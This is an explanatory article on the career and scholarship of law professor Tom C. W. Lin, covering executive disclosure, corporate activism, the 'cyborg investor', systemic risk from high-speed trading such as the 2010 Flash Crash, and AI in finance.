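# Tom C. W. Lin: Career and Work on Financial Regulation

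## Education, legal practice, teaching and corporate law research

Tom C. W. Lin is a law professor at Temple University's Beasley School of Law in Philadelphia, where he holds the Murray H. Shusterman Chair in Transactional and Business Law. He writes about the rules for companies and financial markets, most often where those rules have not kept up with technology or public expectations. His best-known work is about computers in finance, including the use of AI to manipulate markets. In an older line of research, he examines what the people who run large companies must disclose about themselves and what happens when they take sides on public issues.

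### Securities law and its regulators

A security is a tradable investment, such as a share or a bond. Securities law covers how securities are issued and traded, and in the United States it relies largely on disclosure. Officials make companies publish the facts and leave investors to judge whether a company is a good investment. In *Executive Private Misconduct*, Lin (2020) traces this approach to the aftermath of the Great Depression, when Congress passed two statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 deals mainly with new securities and requires a company seeking the public's money to file a registration statement and supply a prospectus, a document describing the business and the offer. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading, requires regular reports from companies and prohibits fraud.

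Companies must disclose a fixed list of items, including their accounts, main risks and executives' pay. This is known as line-item disclosure. Because no list could cover everything, the law also applies a general test, materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. The reasonable investor is a hypothetical person whose judgement courts use to decide whether a fact is material. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, lets private investors sue and makes it unlawful, in connection with buying or selling securities, to misstate a material fact or to omit one needed to keep other statements from being misleading.

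The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal regulator of securities markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. It also regulates most other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset or price. Someone who trades both shares and futures on a share index therefore deals with two regulators.

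### From practice to an endowed chair

Lin earned a B.A. at New York University and a law degree (J.D.) at the University of Pennsylvania. His current Temple Law School faculty biography, *Tom C.W. Lin*, lists two employers before he became an academic: the New York State Office of the Attorney General and the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell in New York City. The biography doesn't date either job or describe the work, but the author's note to his early article *Undressing the CEO* (2009) identifies him as an associate, or non-partner lawyer, at Davis Polk. The note also mentions a certificate in business and public policy from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

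He then joined the faculty of the University of Florida's Levin College of Law. *The New Investor*, the article that established his reputation in financial technology, dates from this period. He must have been at Florida between 2009 and early 2014, because *CEOs and Presidents* listed Temple as his affiliation when it appeared in the *UC Davis Law Review* in April 2014.

Biographies of Lin name different chairs because some are out of date. Temple Law School's *Current Faculty Chairs and Professorships* lists him as Jack E. Feinberg Professor of Litigation from 2019 to 2024 and now as holder of the Shusterman professorship, which Olufunmilayo Arewa held until 2022. *Tom Lin's Page*, on the website of his publisher, Berrett-Koehler, still gives the Feinberg title. Although that chair is in litigation, the page lists his teaching subjects as business organisations, corporations, securities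 regulation, financial technology, financial regulation and compliance (the systems firms use to keep their own staff within the law).

Temple gave Lin its university-wide Lindback Award for Distinguished Teaching in 2018. He also won the law school's George P. Williams Memorial Award for Outstanding Professor of the Year in 2016 and 2023. In 2021, he received the Friel-Scanlan Award for his research. Temple Law School reported that a CFTC commissioner cited his work in remarks at Harvard.

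### What investors may know about an executive's private life

Lin opened *Undressing the CEO* with Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, appearing on stage in San Francisco in the summer of 2008. Jobs looked gaunt, and Apple's share price moved before he spoke. He had been treated for pancreatic cancer in 2004, and investors wondered whether it had returned. Apple called his health a private matter. SEC rules did not address a chief executive's illness, and companies decided for themselves what to disclose. McDonald's promptly told shareholders about its chief executive's cancer in 2004, while the head of Intel made no formal disclosure of his in 1995. Lin argued that companies published more and more about themselves but arguably too little about the people in charge.

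The legal scholar Heminway (2007) had already examined the wider problem of disclosing executives' personal facts. Lin later drew on two of her criticisms: that the existing rules leave too much to executives' discretion, and that they provide no method for weighing the investor's interest against the executive's privacy.

*Executive Private Misconduct* is the main article on the subject. Lin wrote it after the #MeToo movement of 2017, when allegations of sexual misconduct ended the careers of several prominent executives. In it, he turns from illness to behaviour. He claims that American business law has two sets of rules that might require such matters to be disclosed, but that neither fits.

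Corporate law, which comes mostly from the states, imposes fiduciary duties on directors and senior officers, requiring them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Under the duty of care, courts defer to business decisions unless the wrongdoing is clear. In practice, the executive often decides alone whether to tell the board about a private matter. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, hid her relationship with the company's president while they defrauded investors. The duty of loyalty clearly prohibits embezzlement but gives little guidance on private conduct that doesn't involve company property. Directors also have a duty of oversight, which the Delaware court described in the 1996 *Caremark* case. They breach it only by a sustained or systematic failure to supervise, so they run little legal risk by not asking about a colleague's private life.

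Securities law leaves a similar gap. The SEC requires companies to disclose an executive's age, business background, family ties to other executives, and any legal proceedings in the past ten years that bear on ability or integrity. They must also disclose the executive's pay, shareholdings, and dealings with the company worth more than $120,000. The list does not include treatment for alcoholism or a bitter divorce. A board must therefore judge whether such facts are material, and Lin finds no clear precedent or official guidance to help it. The SEC held in 1964 that insiders who ask the public for money must give up some areas of privacy, but nobody has since settled which ones.

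Boards therefore improvise, and Lin gives reasons to expect them to favour the executive. Directors move in the same circles as the chief executive and may owe their seats to him. Employment contracts can make dismissal expensive. The film producer Harvey Weinstein's contract reportedly required him to reimburse his company for payments to third parties over his misconduct, rather than making such misconduct a ground for firing him. When a newspaper eventually publishes the story, shareholders learn of it all at once, and the company may have no successor ready.

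Lin proposes that companies adopt a procedure for handling executive misconduct before any scandal occurs. It sorts cases by the executive's importance and the gravity of the conduct. Directors and senior officers rank highest, followed by their deputies and then by well-known figures who represent the company in public without running it. Conduct ranges from offensive behaviour through minor breaches of company policy or civil law to major or repeated breaches and finally crime. Serious allegations go to the board, while minor matters stay with the personnel department. If serious allegations prove credible, the company should by default disclose them in a press release and a filing with regulators such as the SEC. Because directors are poor judges of their friends, Lin wants an independent committee or an outside law firm to review complaints. He also wants comparable standards for every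 employee. Companies should also by default stop using non-disclosure agreements to settle claims against executives, make arbitration optional in misconduct disputes, and publish yearly figures on complaints.

Lin's second scale ranks wrongs by gravity. Securities law is concerned with how much a fact matters to investors, and gravity is an unreliable measure of that. In Lin's own example, John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, resigned as chairman in 2018 after offensive remarks that had already cost the company a good deal of its market value. Yet offensive remarks sit at the bottom of the scale, where the default is to leave them to the personnel department. Lin acknowledges that a wrong's gravity may not match its impact, and he offers the scheme only as a starting point. Still, it mostly helps a board decide how to handle an accusation and does little to settle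 whether the accusation is material. The scale also leaves out illness, the problem that started the research.

Against this, Lin accepts that executives keep some privacy when they take a senior job, and he is wary of surveillance. In 2006 Hewlett-Packard spied on its directors' communications with journalists to find the source of a leak, and the company ended up with a divided board and several lawsuits. A rule that made directors answerable for what they failed to find out about each other would encourage more spying. Lin's procedure avoids that danger by waiting for an allegation, but it does nothing about conduct that no one reports. Custom may change some of this without new law. In a comment summarised in Temple Law School's *Faculty in the Media*, Lin suggested that the pandemic may have made executives more comfortable disclosing personal struggles.

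### How companies take up social causes

The other half of Lin's corporate law research deals with executives who deliberately speak out in public. His main article on the subject, *Incorporating Social Activism*, appeared in the 2018 volume of the *Boston University Law Review*. Lin finds earlier examples of corporate involvement in social issues in the civil rights movement of the 1960s. He writes that some companies were passive settings for other people's conflicts, as when four Black students sat down at Woolworth's segregated lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960. Some gave money to civil rights organisations, or desegregated before public facilities in their cities did. Others openly defied the Civil Rights Act after 1964. "Passive" understates Woolworth's role, since it enforced segregation at its own counter, but Lin's point is that the company followed local custom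 and did not campaign for it.

Lin argues that companies now take part more openly and more often. He discusses their responses to North Carolina's "bathroom law" of 2016, the first actions of the Trump administration in 2017, and the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. He attributes the change to several developments that reinforced one another. Privatisation and bailouts had brought government and private business closer together, and more people had come to believe that companies owe society something beyond profit. The law had also expanded corporations' political rights, including in campaign finance, while political gridlock gave activists a reason to seek change through companies.

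According to Lin, companies can make activists' campaigns more effective, and activists can open new markets to companies. He also warns of a politicised marketplace, the marginalisation of important issues, and damage to democratic values. Critics have emphasised the last of these most. Fan (2020), a survey of companies' part in social movements, lists among the objections that corporations advocate covertly, already have too much power, and are too self-interested to be fit to bring about change. Lin shares some of this concern. In The Regulatory Review's *A New “Overstory” on Businesses’ Role in Politics* (2025), he said that if people come to expect business leaders to solve public problems, they may lose faith in democratic institutions and want government to run like a firm, even though caring for the sick and the poor may never make a profit.

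Experiments have tested one version of the objection. Some corporate law scholars hold that companies' voluntary good works "crowd out" regulation because the public concludes that someone is already dealing with the problem. University of Chicago Law School's *Do Corporate Good Deeds Change Public Support for Regulation?* (2026) describes two randomised studies of this claim by Hajin Kim, Joshua Macey and Kristen Underhill, with more than 2,800 participants in total. The researchers compared support for regulation among participants who learned about a company's voluntary efforts and those who did not. One study used Coca-Cola's work on plastic waste, a familiar subject. The other used Walmart's measures against neonicotinoids, pesticides that harm bees, a subject most people know little about and might more easily change their minds on. Learning about the companies' efforts barely changed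 support for regulation. The researchers had expected something like this, since a company's action may also signal that a problem is serious or that regulation is feasible, which could offset any crowding out. The result counts against a simple crowding-out account, but it does not test Lin's broader fear, which concerns trust in government over many years and includes far more divisive subjects.

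Lin turned this research into a book for general readers, *The Capitalist and the Activist* (2022), which won a Nautilus Book Award and an Axiom Business Book Awards silver medal in 2023. Introducing the book in *Corporate Social Activism and the New Business of Change*, Lin (2022) wrote that activists once fought over social issues while businesses pursued profit, but that this division has gone. His examples by then ranged from voting rights to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the 2025 interview with The Regulatory Review, he placed more emphasis on the risks of speaking out, naming angry customers, divided shareholders and reprisals from politicians. In the standard example, Disney's chief executive, Bob Chapek, criticised a Florida bill limiting discussion of gender and sexuality in schools, and Governor Ron DeSantis then increased his office's control over the district that governs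 Walt Disney World.

Lin's advice to executives in that interview has four steps, under the acronym AILS. A company should analyse whether an issue fits its values, resources and strategy; internalise its position, so that its own practices match its statements; localise, by preferring issues that affect the places where it works; and specialise, by acting where it has some relevant skill. The advice rests on a view of the corporation that Lin calls a new "overstory", which was also the subject of his Friel-Scanlan lecture at Temple in October 2023. He holds that corporations are political by nature and openly seek profit but are still human institutions, and that a policy debate focused only on profit will miss cases where shareholders and others gain together. He also argues that the more political a firm becomes, the more attractive a target it is for what he calls business warfare, in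 which states attack companies through sanctions or cyberattacks.

Lin's four steps can support opposite decisions, as events in Minnesota in January 2026 show. Early that month, US Border Patrol agents entered a Target store in Richfield and detained two employees (Piazza, 2026). On 24 January a federal agent shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse, in Minneapolis. The next day more than 60 Minnesota chief executives published a letter calling for "immediate de-escalation", which, Fortune (2026) noted, criticised no one and did not ask the immigration officers to leave. In a CNBC survey that Fortune reported a few days later, a third of business leaders said they were making no statement because the matter was "not relevant to their business". Under Lin's third step, a retailer with staff in the Twin Cities has a strong reason to speak, but if its customers are on both sides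 of the immigration debate, it also has a respectable reason to keep quiet under his first. The framework does not rank either step above the other.

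## The investor as part human, part machine

A board that hides a chief executive's illness has to guess whether a reasonable investor would care. In his best-known article, Lin asks who that investor is now that software does so much of the trading.

### The reasonable investor in a fraud case

According to Guan (2025), in *Securities Fraud and the Market for Individual Stocks*, an investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove a materially misleading statement, made with scienter (broadly, an intent to deceive) in connection with a securities transaction; the investor's reliance on the statement; an economic loss; and a causal link between the statement and the loss. Courts judge materiality by what would matter to a hypothetical reasonable investor, not by what mattered to the plaintiff. They apply the "total mix" test from *TSC Industries*, which the Supreme Court extended to Rule 10b-5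 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). If the fact would not have mattered to the hypothetical investor, the claim fails even if the lie was deliberate. Rose (2017), in *The "Reasonable Investor" of Federal Securities Law*, points out that Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over a false registration statement, also requires materiality.

*Basic* also made large class actions practical through the fraud-on-the-market presumption. When shares trade in an active market, courts presume that investors relied on the share price and that the price reflected the company's public statements. A shareholder can therefore sue over a false statement without having read it.

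Courts have never agreed on a full description of the reasonable investor. In *Reasonable Investor(s)*, Lin (2015) writes that the investor is usually pictured as a human being of average wealth and financial knowledge who reasons perfectly, buys for the long term and does not interfere with management. Rose compares the standard with the "reasonable person" of accident law and concludes that the investor version creates more uncertainty, which makes it more harmful.

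### Cyborg finance and the new investor

In *The New Investor* (2013), Lin argues that finance has become "cyborg finance", an industry in which humans and machines make decisions together. When he sent the article to the SEC with his *Comments on the Cybersecurity Roundtable* (2014), he told the agency that many financial choices now came from hybrid decision-makers, who fit poorly with traditional securities regulation.

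In the 1990s, electronic networks let firms trade on an exchange without a salesperson or dealer in between. The SEC encouraged the change with new rules, including Regulation National Market System in 2005, which linked competing trading venues into one market. Lin describes two overlapping kinds of trading that resulted. In algorithmic trading, a program buys, sells or holds according to preset formulas, often with no human involvement once installed. In high-frequency trading, computers make huge numbers of trades within seconds or milliseconds. By 2011, high-frequency trading accounted for about 60% of the shares traded each day in the United States. Beyond trading, the asset manager BlackRock used its Aladdin system to allocate clients' money and measure their risks.

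Lin compares the investor of this new industry with two older models. The rational investor of economics takes in all the available information and chooses the best return without emotion. Behavioural researchers describe a more familiar investor, who is overconfident, too optimistic and too afraid of losses, and who makes predictable mistakes. In 1999, for example, shares in a company named Computer Literacy rose 33% in a day when it renamed itself fatbrain.com.

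The "new investor" is roughly an error-prone person with a computer. Lin gives this investor better information, greater speed, access to more kinds of assets, and tools that keep fear and greed in check. He adds humility about the limits of human knowledge and of models. The result is a "modest cyborg", which Lin calls an aspirational figure.

"Aspirational" is an awkward word for a concept meant to correct the law's unrealistic picture of investors. Lin's examples range from a hedge fund's trading program to a Charles Schwab customer checking a portfolio balance online. The program has the speed, but humility is a human quality. Together, the traits describe an investor that someone might hope to become, rather than a group for whom a regulator could write a rule.

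### One annual report, two readers

Lin's legal argument has three steps:

1. Lawmakers and courts assume one kind of investor, a rational human who holds shares for the long term.
2. Machines now make many of the trades, or people make them with a machine's help.
3. Rules that rest on the old assumption therefore misfire.

The trading figures support the claim about machines. The claim about lawmakers is too strong, and Lin conceded in 2015 that regulators know investors differ and sometimes write rules accordingly. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that machines differ from the assumed investor in a way that affects how a rule works.

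Suppose a company publishes an annual report. In a note on page 140, it warns that a customer responsible for a third of its sales may leave. The printed accounts correctly give the company's debt as $400 million, but the computer-readable data file published with them lists it as $40 million. A retired shareholder reads the chairman's letter and the summary, while a trading program reads everything within seconds and trades.

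The shareholder never sees the note about the customer, but the trading program detects it. A court would probably treat the note as disclosed to both, because the law assumes that a reasonable investor reads and understands the whole report. In this case, that assumption holds for the program but not for the shareholder, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Lin's argument. In reasoning power, at least, a trading program is closer to the law's ideal investor than any retired shareholder is.

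The data file is a better example for Lin's argument. The shareholder would never open it, but the wrong figure could determine the program's trade. A judge who imagines an ordinary reader with the correct accounts might well find the error immaterial. But the error can still affect human investors through the share price. If enough programs buy because of it, the shares rise, and a pensioner who buys that afternoon pays too much.

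The old picture of the investor is least accurate about how long people hold shares. Lin quotes an estimate that the average holding period for a share fell from four years at the end of the Second World War to two months in 2008 and 22 seconds in 2011. Most shareholders can't be selling that quickly, so the last figure must reflect a small number of very fast traders. But someone who sells after 22 seconds has little use for a company's warning about next year's sales, except as a clue to what the share price will do next.

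### Bainbridge's objections and Lin's reply

The *UCLA Law Review* asked the corporate law scholar Stephen Bainbridge to respond to the article. In *The New Investor Cliffhanger*, Bainbridge (2013) praises Lin's research but compares reading the article to finishing a very long novel that stops before the end. He lists eleven "cliffhangers", or problems that Lin raises but doesn't solve. Some are jokes, such as "Computers are really important" followed by "Computers are really, really important". The serious ones include flash crashes, cybercrime and the two dangers Lin called "too fast to save" and "too linked to fail". Bainbridge finds that Lin calls for attention to each of these but never explains what regulators should do. The complaint was fair in 2013, but Lin published ten principles for regulators the following year.

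Bainbridge also rejects the claim that "we are all cyborgs". Individuals directly owned only 38% of US shares in 2009, and ordinary people increasingly invested through pension and mutual funds. They did not use the fast trading systems that worried Lin.

This answers the slogan well but the article less well. Bainbridge's figure measures who owns shares, while Lin's 60% measures who trades them, so both can be true. Bainbridge's figure also supports Lin a little, because savers who invest through a fund depend on whatever software its managers use. Individual investors have since adopted some of the technology. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that many investors now rely on generative AI to guide their decisions. But someone who consults a chatbot before buying a share is a cyborg only in a loose sense, and trades no faster than before.

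Bainbridge was "fully persuaded" that the legal idea of the reasonable investor needed rethinking, so the lack of a proposal frustrated him all the more. He illustrates the difficulty with *United States v. Sayre* (2011), a securities fraud case in which the trial judge refused to define "reasonable investor" for the jury. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal because the concept lay within jurors' "ordinary experience and understanding". Bainbridge doubts that this can remain true if Lin is right about technology while most people are still not cyborgs. He asks whether "Wall Street's Skynets", a reference to the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, could find a jury of their peers. The decision is unpublished and doesn't bind later courts, but it shows the problem well, because jurors who can imagine themselves as the retired shareholder can't do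 the same with a program that trades on a data file.

In *Vistas of Finance*, Lin (2013) accepts the point about jurors and proposes that regulators create a legal category, the cyborg investor, with minimum levels of computing power, trading speed and financial sophistication. It could fall within the existing category of accredited investors, the people and institutions that the SEC allows to buy certain securities without the protection of full registration. Lin adds that regulators could let companies disclose more information, and more kinds of it, because machines now read many company filings.

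The reply leaves the minimum levels blank, and a footnote leaves the detailed definition to later research. It is also unclear who the investor would be. A program might belong to a software firm, run on a broker's computers and trade with a pension fund's money, and any of the three could be the "cyborg". Lin also does not say what legal consequences membership would have, so a judge in a case like *Sayre* would still not know how to instruct the jury. Accredited status mainly gives access to private offerings, whereas the misleading data file is a problem in public markets.

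Fuller disclosure is the more practical part of the reply, but it depends on machines interpreting filings accurately. Bloomberg Law's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes investors who use AI models to compare filings across years, and companies that word their filings so that the models are more likely to miss or understate bad news. Longer filings would give such companies more places to hide it. Lin's idea works better for raw data in a fixed format, which leaves less room for clever wording.

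### Investment or speculation

William Bratton, another scholar of corporate law, liked the article but objected to Lin's description of the new investor as a modern version of the "intelligent investor" in Benjamin Graham's classic book of that name. In *Cyber Finance Considered*, a review on the legal site Jotwell, Bratton (2013) replies that Graham's generation separated investment, which was always good, from speculation, which was sometimes destructive. Bratton classes algorithmic and high-frequency trading as speculation and so views them less favorably than Lin does. He calls this a comment on the paper, "not a criticism".

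Bratton's objection to Lin's optimism is still a serious one. Graham admired patience and attention to what a business was worth, and holding a share for seconds, as some programs do, involves neither. But the objection is too broad when it covers all algorithmic trading. Betterment and Wealthfront, which Lin mentions in 2015, use algorithms to spread ordinary customers' savings across investments. A customer who leaves money there for thirty years is investing.

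The distinction matters less in court. A federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968) that speculators are "reasonable" investors too, with the same right to protection as conservative traders. Bratton's doubt is therefore relevant to whether regulators should welcome high-speed trading, but it doesn't give them a reason to let companies lie to high-speed traders.

### Several kinds of reasonable investor

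In *Reasonable Investor(s)*, Lin returns to the missing definition and broadens his complaint. He argues that the law's ideal investor differs from people who make predictable mistakes, activists who press managers for change, wealthy experts, and funds, companies and governments. He proposes adding another legal type, the "algorithmic investor", in place of the cyborg investor of 2013.

The article doesn't supply the definition. Lin avoids technical detail because it would soon be out of date, and leaves regulators to set standards with the industry's help. He adds the trading strategy, the amount of money under management and the intended users to the three measures in *Vistas of Finance*, but again sets no thresholds. Without some threshold, neither a firm nor a judge can tell which investors qualify. His worry about obsolescence is reasonable, since a speed threshold set in 2015 might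 have meant little five years later. But regulators can update a definition, and Lin notes that the SEC has kept refining its definition of accredited investors, which is his model, since introducing it in 1982.

Under Lin's proposal, courts would judge materiality by what matters to similar investors. If a hedge fund claimed that a seller of complex securities had hidden something in a private offering, the court would ask what mattered to a sophisticated investor. An error in published computer code might be material only to algorithmic investors. Lin also expects regulators who recognise different types of investor to write narrower rules, some with expiry dates, and to test them on one group before extending them to others. He points out that the SEC already sorts companies this way. In 2005, it divided companies that issue securities into four classes, from well-known seasoned issuers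 down to firms that file no regular reports, and adapted its offering rules to each.

The hedge fund example works because the seller knows who the buyers are, but a listed company publishes one report for everybody. If materiality varied with the reader, the company's lawyers would have to plan for the most demanding type, so Lin's narrower standard would broaden the company's duty. Class actions are also difficult because they join buyers of every type in one claim. Lin accepts that such cases would go on much as before, at least in the near term. Guan faces a related problem with people who buy shares out of political loyalty or on an online personality's recommendation. Recognising their motives might widen what counts as material, but it could also make it harder to prove that a whole class relied on the same statement.

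No court or SEC rule appears to have adopted the cyborg investor or the algorithmic investor. The *TSC Industries* test still refers to one reasonable investor. Financial researchers have been more willing to treat software as a participant in its own right, and CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) puts large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a distinct category. On disclosure, the SEC has recently leaned in the opposite direction from Lin. Bloomberg Law reports that, under the Trump administration, the agency has argued that the filings it requires can be far too long.

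## Systemic risk from speed, links and opacity

Systemic risk is the danger that one failure or shock spreads and destabilises the whole financial system. For example, if a bank's trading software loses enough money in an afternoon, the bank may be unable to repay its lenders, and the lenders' customers may suffer even if they have never used such software.

The best-known form of systemic risk is "too big to fail", in which a firm is so large and important to the economy that a government will rescue it with public money. In 2008, the US government put $85 billion into the insurer AIG in exchange for a majority stake. In *The New Financial Industry* (2014), Lin argues that technology has added two risks that will be at least as pressing. "Too fast to save" is the risk that losses spread before anyone can intervene. "Too linked to fail" is the risk that a firm of any size endangers the system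 through its connections.

A hypothetical example shows how risk from speed differs from risk from links. Suppose a faulty program at a small fund sends 1,000 orders a second, each buying $5,000 of shares. If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to react, the program will have sent 30,000 orders and bought $150 million of shares. An automatic limit that acted within a tenth of a second would have stopped it at 100 orders and $500,000. So far the problem is speed, and only the fund has lost money. But suppose the fund bought the shares with borrowed money and can't repay it. Its lenders sell the shares, the price falls, and other funds that hold them lose money too. These further losses come from the links between firms, and they would be the same if the fund had bought the shares over a month.

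### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Lin's main example of excessive speed began at about 2:32 p.m., when Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, started a program to sell $4.1 billion of E-Mini S&P futures. These contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program sold "without regard to price or time" and finished in about twenty minutes. An order of that size would once have taken hours or days.

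Other programs also sold, and the futures fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. At 2:45:28 an automatic brake at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, futures prices began to steady, but shares kept falling. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, reached a low 9.16% below the previous day's close before recovering most of the loss by 3 p.m. About $1 trillion of market value had been lost in less than half an hour. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $40 to one cent, while those of the auction house Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99.

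By the times Lin gives in *The New Investor*, Waddell & Reed's sale started at 2:32 and lasted twenty minutes, so it was still running when the exchange paused trading. Other programs that sold large blocks of futures must have been selling alongside it, though Lin writes that they began seconds after it was complete. This makes it harder to say which program a supervisor should have switched off. The SEC and the CFTC, which investigated together, found that automated traders had made buyers scarcer and price swings worse, but did not put all the blame on them.

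Lin quotes Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, who compared the episode with the 1987 stock market crash. Regulators could feasibly have stepped in during the 1987 crash, but in 2010 their chance could have passed in the time it takes to blink.

The comparison is right that people couldn't act in time, but automated intervention did come in time, at least in the futures market, so "too fast to save" overstates what happened. Most of the losses also reversed the same afternoon, and Lin names no firm that failed because of them. The Flash Crash shows that prices can collapse faster than officials can act, but not that such a collapse can bring down the financial system.

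Automatic trading pauses can also fail. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price had moved by 10% within five minutes. That September, a faulty algorithm sent shares in the utility Progress Energy from $44.57 to $4.57 within minutes. The pause took effect, but the price kept falling on Nasdaq.

Some of Lin's other examples have little to do with speed. He mentions a trader whose $69 billion of unauthorised positions nearly destroyed the French bank Société Générale in 2008. The trader built them up over several months, so the bank had time to intervene but didn't know it needed to.

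### How a small firm can endanger large ones

Lin's example of "too linked to fail" is the 1998 rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, arranged the $3.6 billion rescue, and other financial firms supplied the money. The fund had fewer than 200 employees, but its failure would have caused heavy losses at many investment banks and panic on Wall Street.

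Headcount is a poor measure of a hedge fund's size, since a few people can control enormous positions with borrowed money. Most of Lin's later examples, such as the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the government debts of Greece, Italy and Spain, were large by any measure. A 2013 trading error at a medium-sized Chinese brokerage, which he mentions only in a footnote, fits his claim about smaller firms better.

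His account of links also covers firms that have no dealings with each other. If many funds use similar strategies, they may share a mistaken assumption and sell at the same moment. Each sale lowers the price and prompts the next program to sell. A regulator who examined only the contracts between the funds would miss this risk. This is Lin's most useful addition to the older idea of contagion between banks, because it means that individually cautious firms can still be dangerous as a group.

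### Three weaknesses and ten principles

Lin blames the difficulty of regulating this industry on jurisdiction, origination and resources. Jurisdiction is a problem because markets cross the boundaries between countries and agencies. Some firms face several regulators with conflicting rules, while some activities escape supervision. Credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, had little oversight for years before the 2008 crisis. The Flash Crash crossed a boundary between two United States agencies when it spread from the CFTC's markets to the SEC's.

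Lin uses "origination" to mean that lawmakers usually write financial rules after a disaster, while firms invent products whenever they see a profit. Congress created the SEC after the Great Depression and passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law of recent decades, after the 2008 crisis. The third weakness is regulators' limited funding. The CFTC's budget rose from $111 million to about $200 million over roughly five years, while the markets it oversaw grew more than tenfold. In 2013, some federal agencies still used floppy disks to submit documents to the government's official journal.

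Lin's response is a set of ten principles for designing rules:

| Principle | What regulators should do |
|---|---|
| Embrace reality | Write rules for investors and firms as they now are |
| Enhance disclosure | Require more data, including raw data that software can analyse |
| Slow down | Set safer speeds and install better brakes |
| Mind the gaps | Watch for business moving to places where rules are weak |
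| Coordinate | Bring agencies' and countries' rules closer together |
| Trust but verify | Let the industry police more of itself under government oversight |
| Customize | Prefer narrow rules to a single rule for everyone |
| Incentivize | Reward good conduct as well as punishing bad conduct |
| Promote self-insurance | Make the industry pay for its own failures |
| Review, renew, reform, or relinquish | Give rules expiry dates and scheduled reviews |

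"Slow down" is the most concrete. Besides pauses in trading, Lin suggests kill switches, which shut down a malfunctioning system. He also wants the government to release sensitive figures, such as unemployment data, from several places at once, which would make any single location less valuable. Firms pay to put their computers next to an exchange's because, by one estimate, every 100 miles adds a millisecond to a trade. Private firms can also slow trading. In 2013 the Royal Bank of Canada delayed customers' orders so that high-speed traders could not take advantage of them.

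Several of the principles deal with links, and their advice is less consistent. Under "trust but verify", Lin notes that the largest American banks have lent heavily to one another, which gives them a reason to monitor each other's health. He suggests strengthening that incentive with special debt securities. But these loans also make the banks "too linked to fail", and adding more links would give losses more ways to spread. Banks also had reason to watch each other before 2008, yet Lehman Brothers, as Lin concedes in a footnote, fooled both regulators and trading partners by disguising its borrowing at the end of each quarter. In another footnote, he quotes John Mack, who said "We cannot control ourselves" in 2009 as head of Morgan Stanley.

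Self-insurance involves a similar trade-off. Lin discusses higher capital requirements, which make each firm keep more of its own money to absorb losses, and an insurance fund financed by transaction fees. Capital protects a firm without tying it to others. A shared fund protects taxpayers, but it makes healthy firms pay for failed ones, possibly during a crisis. Lin doesn't specify an order, but on this reasoning capital should come first and the fund second.

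Lin wants agencies to cooperate but keep competing, because firms might all react alike if every regulator imposed the same way of measuring risk. He also prefers rules that expire, which is harder to reconcile with his own history of regulation. He describes financial rules as the children of busts and scandals that become "orphans in boom times". A rule written after a crash would then come up for renewal when memories had faded and the industry was lobbying against it. Lin cites the legal scholar John Coffee as an opponent of expiry dates in financial regulation. Scheduled reviews without automatic expiry would avoid most of this danger and still let regulators remove rules that no longer make sense.

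On 29 April 2014, Lin sent this article and *The New Investor* to the SEC, which had asked for comments after a meeting on cybersecurity. His covering letter makes four points:

1. Cyber threats to fast, connected markets can create the risks he calls "too fast to save" and "too linked to fail".
2. Traditional regulation fits poorly with part-human, part-machine decision-makers.
3. Regulators should use incentives as well as penalties to make firms improve their cybersecurity quickly.
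4. Private regulation of cybersecurity should grow and do more to complement the government's.

The letter doesn't propose a rule. The article is slightly more specific on the third point and suggests tax credits or faster tax write-offs for firms that invest in security.

### Financial AI in 2019

In *Artificial Intelligence, Finance, and the Law* (2019), Lin widens the subject from fast trading to AI throughout finance, including lending, research and investment advice. He groups the dangers into four categories: the limits of computer code, biased data, cyber threats and systemic risk.

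The part about code is the most outdated. Lin wrote that AI "cannot fully decipher a simple common human phrase like 'it's fine'", but language models can now usually tell from the surrounding conversation whether the phrase expresses agreement or irritation. He also thought that machines could not yet use language consistently enough for negotiations or legal interpretation, but current models routinely draft and analyse contracts. He claimed that smart machines need humans to write their initial code, but AI now writes a large share of new software.

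Lin's argument about markets has held up better. A model simplifies the world, and people can behave in ways it doesn't allow for. Before 2008, many risk models failed to account for a collapse in US house prices, and firms trusted them anyway. Improving a model's language skills doesn't remove this problem. Even when a forecast is good, if many firms trade on it, their trades change the prices it predicted.

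Lin illustrates the problem of biased data with a hypothetical system trained on records of professional employees from the 1940s to the 1970s. It would probably recommend hiring white men, because employers of the time did. A lending system could similarly recommend higher interest rates for veterans or some minorities without anyone considering whether that was acceptable. He wants people involved at critical decision points. He also warns of cyber threats from employees and contractors as well as foreign governments and criminals. IBM found in 2019 that finance and insurance suffered more attacks than any other industry.

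In the section on systemic risk, Lin suggests that a firm could become "too big to fail" because it holds so much data, rather than so much money, but he doesn't explain how. This could happen with a service like Aladdin, BlackRock's risk system, which the federal government used during the 2008 crisis when deciding what to do about Bear Stearns, AIG and others. If such a service shut down suddenly, its clients might not know what they owned or how much they could safely lend. Many would stop trading at once, and the government would be under pressure to keep the service running.

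A failed data firm should be easier to deal with than a failed bank, because another company can copy its database and take on the staff who run it, while a bank's losses remain after it closes. Requiring essential data firms to prepare for such a transfer would address much of the risk without a bailout.

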